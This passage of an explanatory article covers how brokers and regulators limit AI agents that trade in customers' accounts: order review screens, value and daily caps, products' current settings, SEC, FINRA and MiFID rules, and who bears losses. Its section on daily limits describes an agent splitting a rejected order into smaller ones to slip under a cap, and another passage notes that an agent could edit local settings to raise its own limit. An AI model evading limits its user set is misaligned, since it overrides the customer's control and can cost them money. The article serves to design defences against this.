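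The broker could also mark unusual fields, for example with "10 times your usual order" next to the quantity. This helps if the software marks the field that contains the mistake. If it marks the price and the mistake is in the account, the customer may check the price and skip the rest. Marking many fields would repeat the problem of Citigroup's 711 warnings, so one or two marks per order is a sensible maximum.

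A more demanding design leaves the quantity blank and has the customer enter what they expect. In the Alphabet example, the customer would type 20, and the software would then show that the order is for 12. The AI's figure has to stay hidden until the customer has entered a number, or they will copy it. The screen should also ask for a figure the customer knows, so after a request for $10,000 of Bank of America, it should ask for the dollar amount.

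The software should use the typed figure only for comparison with the AI's. If the typed figure replaced the AI's, a typing error could make a correct order wrong. Similarly, He and colleagues found that people who could edit a correct plan often made it worse.

A delay is easier to build, since the broker only has to keep the approve button inactive for a few seconds. But it gives the customer no new information, and someone who doesn't want to read can look at something else until the button works.

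Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which an AI suggested ways to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some of the 199 participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got a suggestion and an explanation right away, but still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these mistakes most. A broker that tests order reviews by asking customers which one they like could therefore pick the least effective one.

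Regulators have also run experiments with trading apps, but the best-known ones tested features that encourage trading. In a 2022 experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, people who earned nearly worthless points for trading on a simulated platform made 39% more trades. This is good evidence that small design choices affect how people trade, but it doesn't show whether a blank quantity field would help them spot a wrong order. A broker could test that by planting errors in orders and randomly assigning customers to different screens.

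### What the extra effort costs

Typing a figure might take ten seconds. That's trivial for someone who makes four trades a month, but someone who makes 50 a day would spend more than eight minutes a day on it.

The price can also move while the customer is typing or waiting. For a share with a typical yearly volatility of 30%, the usual move is about 0.03% in five seconds and 0.3% in ten minutes, or roughly $3 and $30 on a $10,000 order. The move is about as likely to help the customer as to hurt, so short delays cost little on average. They can cost more when the order reacts to news, because other traders are reacting too. A customer who wants to sell during a crash could lose far more than $30 while waiting for a button to become active.

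Brokers could therefore drop the delay for orders that reduce a position. They should still require some review, because an order to sell everything can also result from the AI misreading an instruction.

People can get used to these designs too. A customer who types "$500" every Monday may eventually do it without looking at the rest of the screen. In the study of app permissions by Vance and colleagues, changing the screen's appearance slowed this process, but moving the fields around on a trading screen could cause mistakes. It's safer to keep the layout fixed and use the demanding version only for the few orders that the rules pick out.

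### How fixed limits work

The most basic fixed limit is a cap on the value of one order. With a $10,000 cap, the broker accepts an order for 198 Bank of America shares worth $9,999 and rejects one for 1,980 shares. The cap should apply to the order's value at the limit price or the market price, whichever is higher, so that it also blocks orders like Mizuho's.

A quantity cap is a useful backup to a value cap. If the price feed fails, as it did at Citigroup, software can still detect that an order for 1,980 shares exceeds a limit of 1,000. But a quantity cap is a poor substitute, because 1,000 shares could cost $1,000 or $500,000. Options need their own limit, since an order for 500 contracts could pass a cap of 1,000.

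A list of permitted instruments works well against look-alike tickers. If the customer allows Ford Motor and 20 other companies, an order for the ticker FORD fails. But a list containing both classes of Alphabet shares wouldn't stop the agent from selling the wrong class.

A price band rejects limit prices too far from the market. With a 5% band and Bank of America at $50.50, the broker would reject a limit of $55 but accept one of $52. An agent that sets the limit at $52 by mistake could still cost the customer up to $297 extra on 198 shares, so a band mainly stops large errors.

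Rate limits cap how many orders an agent can send in a given time. They matter most when an agent is stuck in a loop, because it can repeat a mistake 60 times a minute, which a person rarely does.

Finally, customers can give the agent a separate account with a fixed amount of money. If the account contains $5,000 and doesn't allow borrowing or short selling, the agent can't lose more than about $5,000. This is the most dependable limit because nobody has to predict what kind of mistake the agent will make. It stops being dependable if the customer sets up automatic transfers to refill the account.

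### Current settings

| Product | Limit on money | Limit on what the agent can trade | Limit on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| tastytrade, MCP server | $50,000 effect on buying power per order, by default | No new orders in frozen accounts | Quantity ceilings for the account; limits on calls per second |
| Robinhood, Agentic account | The money in that account | Depends on which products Robinhood has opened to agents | Not specified |
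| Interactive Brokers, AI Partition | Cash the customer moves in; no borrowing | Eligible stocks and stock options; no short selling, penny stocks or fractional shares | Slower submission; day orders only |
| Coinbase for Agents | User-set capital limit in a separate sub-account | User-set list of permitted assets | User-set cap on trade size |

The entries for Coinbase, a crypto exchange, come from Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that Coinbase compares the arrangement to handing over a gift card instead of full account access.

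The tastytrade setting MAX_ORDER_NOTIONAL_USD caps an order's effect on buying power, although its name suggests a limit on the order's full value. In a margin account, a share purchase typically uses buying power equal to half its price. The mistaken order for 1,980 Bank of America shares costs $99,990, so it would use $49,995 of buying power and pass the default cap by $5, before fees. The same cap would stop the order in an account without borrowing.

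Selling shares normally frees buying power instead of using it, so this cap may not stop an agent that sells too much. The separate limits on quantity might stop it if they are low enough.

tastytrade's rate limits are also too loose to protect a customer's savings. The overall ceiling is 50 calls a second. Each order takes two calls, one for the dry run and one to submit it, so that ceiling alone would allow 25 orders a second. tastytrade also has lower limits for particular actions, which may apply first, but rate limits like these mainly keep servers from getting overloaded.

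Customers can change the $50,000 cap, and most should probably lower it. They can also turn on a read-only mode that blocks all 14 tools for making changes. tastytrade sensibly designed the server to block these tools if the customer misspells the setting's value. A limit on the broker's servers is safer, because this server and its settings are on the customer's computer, where an agent with permission to edit files could raise the cap.

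Robinhood limits the agent's trading to a separate account but lets it read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history. At first, agents could place only ordinary share purchases and sales. By 1 July, five weeks after the launch, Robinhood had added options and confirmed that crypto was next, according to Finder. A customer who relied on "shares only" as a safety limit would have lost it without changing any settings.

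The AI Partition at Interactive Brokers is stricter, which makes some strategies awkward. To sell weekly call options against 100-share lots, for example, the agent would first have to buy 100 shares inside the partition. For Bank of America at $50.50 a share, that takes $5,050 in cash, even if the customer already holds enough shares in the main account.

### Ten orders of $9,000

A cap on each order can stop a single large order, but it doesn't limit the total. Suppose a customer has $100,000 in cash and a cap of $10,000 per order. If the agent misreads a request and tries to buy $90,000 of one stock, the broker rejects the order because it's above the cap.

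But an agent that gets an error message often tries another way to finish the job. It might split the purchase into ten orders of $9,000, each of which is below the cap. The customer ends up with the same unwanted $90,000 position. A daily limit of $20,000 stops this at the third order:

| Order | Value | Total for the day | With only the $10,000 cap | With a $20,000 daily limit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
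| First | $9,000 | $9,000 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Second | $9,000 | $18,000 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Third | $9,000 | $27,000 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Fourth to tenth | $63,000 | $90,000 | Accepted | Rejected |

The customer still gets $18,000 of a stock they didn't want. If it drops 10% before they notice, they lose $1,800 instead of $9,000.

How the broker calculates the total matters a lot:

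- It has to include orders that haven't filled yet. Otherwise, the agent could have ten orders waiting at once, and all of them could fill.
- It shouldn't subtract sales from purchases. An agent that buys and sells $9,000 of the same stock all day would have a total near zero while losing money on every round trip.
- It should cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. With a reset at midnight, an agent could spend $18,000 in the evening session and another $18,000 the next morning.

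If sales count toward the limit, the agent may use it up before the customer needs to get out of a position. The customer should still be able to sell by hand, because the limit is meant to restrict the agent.

tastytrade lists a cap for each order but no daily total. Customers can get a similar effect at any broker by keeping only $20,000 in the agent's account. This limits how much the agent can hold at one time, but not how often it can trade, because the money from each sale is available for another purchase.

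Fixed limits also make selective approval easier to set up. For example, a customer could let orders under $2,000 go through without approval, approve those between $2,000 and $10,000, and have the broker reject anything larger. The customer should have to leave the order screen to raise the top limit, because a limit that one click there can override is only another warning. Ideally, the change would take effect the next day.

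### What the law makes firms check

US brokers have had to check orders automatically since long before customers connected AI agents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must block orders that:

- exceed a credit or capital limit that the firm has set for the customer
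- appear to be mistakes, because the price or size is outside the firm's limits or the order looks like a duplicate
- break rules that apply before a trade, such as restrictions on who can trade a security

The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The checks apply to AI-prepared orders just as they do to any others.

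The rule leaves the numbers to the firm, and a limit that makes sense for the firm may do little to protect an individual customer. Suppose a broker rejects share orders above $1 million. That limit stops orders that could disturb the market or leave the broker with a large unpaid debt, but neither it nor the credit limit stops a $99,990 order from a customer with $100,000. The order is ordinary to the broker, since plenty of other customers buy that much Bank of America on purpose.

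The duplicate check has the same weakness. Two identical orders within a second are suspicious, but customers sometimes buy the same stock twice in one morning, so a broker that blocked every repeat order would get a lot of complaints.

A 2017 regulation under MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have price bands, caps on the value and volume of each order, and limits on the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

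The same regulation has a rule that would suit retail agents well. A firm has to limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. When the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches it off until a designated employee turns it back on. For a retail customer, this could mean that "buy $100 whenever the stock drops 2%" stops after five purchases until the customer renews it. The customer would approve the strategy once instead of approving five small orders.

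MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. An agent that trades on its own fits this definition. But the rules' duties fall on investment firms, and someone trading their own savings isn't one. It's less clear how much a broker has to do when it only passes on orders from a customer's agent.

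In Sweden, no supervisor is responsible for private investors' own agents, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*. The article contrasts this with Avanza Sigma, a Swedish broker's service in which an algorithm picks the shares. A licensed firm manages the money and answers for the service, so customers get a suitability assessment and a complaints process. They need at least one million kronor to join.

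### Who pays for a wrong order

If a wrong order gets past the review and the limits, the broker's terms generally leave the loss with the customer. Finder reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

The companies word their terms slightly differently. Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for trades by AI agents. Public makes customers solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before activating it. Interactive Brokers makes them responsible for reviewing and editing each AI-drafted instruction, and tastytrade makes them responsible for monitoring their AI and for every order. Coinbase's separate advisory product is registered as a fiduciary, meaning it has a legal duty to put customers' interests first, but its customers still accept full responsibility for their trading.

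A confirmation step doesn't usually move the loss from the customer to the broker. If anything, it strengthens the broker's position, because the broker can show that the customer saw the order and approved it. The approval record could help the customer if it shows that the order on the screen differed from the one the broker sent. Terms about the AI's mistakes may not cover a mistake by the broker's own software.

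Terms of service can't settle every question. In a LexBlog analysis of Robinhood's product, lawyers at Husch Blackwell say that an agent that chooses trades might legally be giving investment advice. If so, it's unclear whether the adviser would be the company that built the agent or the broker that connected it. The lawyers expect developers, platforms and users to argue over who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

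The lawyers also suggest that "all risk" could make customers responsible for civil, regulatory or even criminal violations by their agents. The criminal part seems doubtful, because a customer and a broker can agree on who bears a trading loss but not on whom a prosecutor can charge. As the lawyers explain, offences such as spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) depend on intent, and it's hard to say who had that intent if the agent came up with the orders.

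### What FINRA has told brokers

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk to investors, firms and markets. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict them. These suggestions resemble the approval rules, records and fixed limits described above, but the chapter doesn't specify a cap or require approval of each order.

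FINRA addresses this advice to firms that are exploring and developing AI agents. When a customer connects their own copy of Claude, the broker hasn't developed the agent and may not know how the customer has configured it. The advice about limits would still make sense because the broker controls the account, but the advice about testing and monitoring the model is much harder to apply.

In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agents that firms are beginning to explore. He says they operate with varying levels of human oversight and that the post creates no new requirements. In October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' obligations don't change because of AI, but that having accountable people will become more important as agents act more independently, according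 to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

### The questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents in retail brokerage accounts. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), requested answers by 31 July. Three of the questions bear directly on approval and limits:

- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approval procedures?
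- Does a customer's choice to use an outside AI agent reduce any of the broker's legal duties, including supervision and getting customers a good price?
- Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents act on made-up or outdated information, or on commands from an attacker?

The members also asked whether similar agents could all make the same trades at once and cause bigger price swings. Approval and limits on single accounts wouldn't do much to prevent that. If 100,000 customers each approve a sensible $5,000 sale of the same stock on the same morning, every order passes every check, but the sales total $500 million.

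Atkins had partly addressed the question about brokers' duties before he received it. In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026), he argued that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, though he was speaking for himself, not for the SEC. The principle clearly covers Robinhood's own in-app agents. It's less helpful when the customer connects an outside agent, because the broker, the AI company and the customer could each claim that someone else deployed it. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) makes this point.

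That article, a personal blog post written with AI help, also reports that the SEC had not publicly answered by 13 August. The post is a weak source and miscounts the letter's signers as eight, but no public reply seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered the members privately, and it has no legal obligation to answer because the letter was a request from members of the minority party.

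Later SEC statements haven't filled the gap. On 23 October, the agency's examiners published their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which include how firms monitor the AI they use for trading, according to National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. Examiners will also check whether firms' controls match what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. If they apply this check to AI connections, a broker that promises confirmation of every trade could have to show what enforces it. That would be useful, but a broker that openly offers no confirmation step would pass the same check.

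A few days earlier, the head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers had told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and warned that guidance may be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Brokerage customers are in much the same position. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has announced a standard cap for AI agents, so customers who want one that fits their account have to set it themselves, or put only as much money in the agent's account as they can afford to lose.
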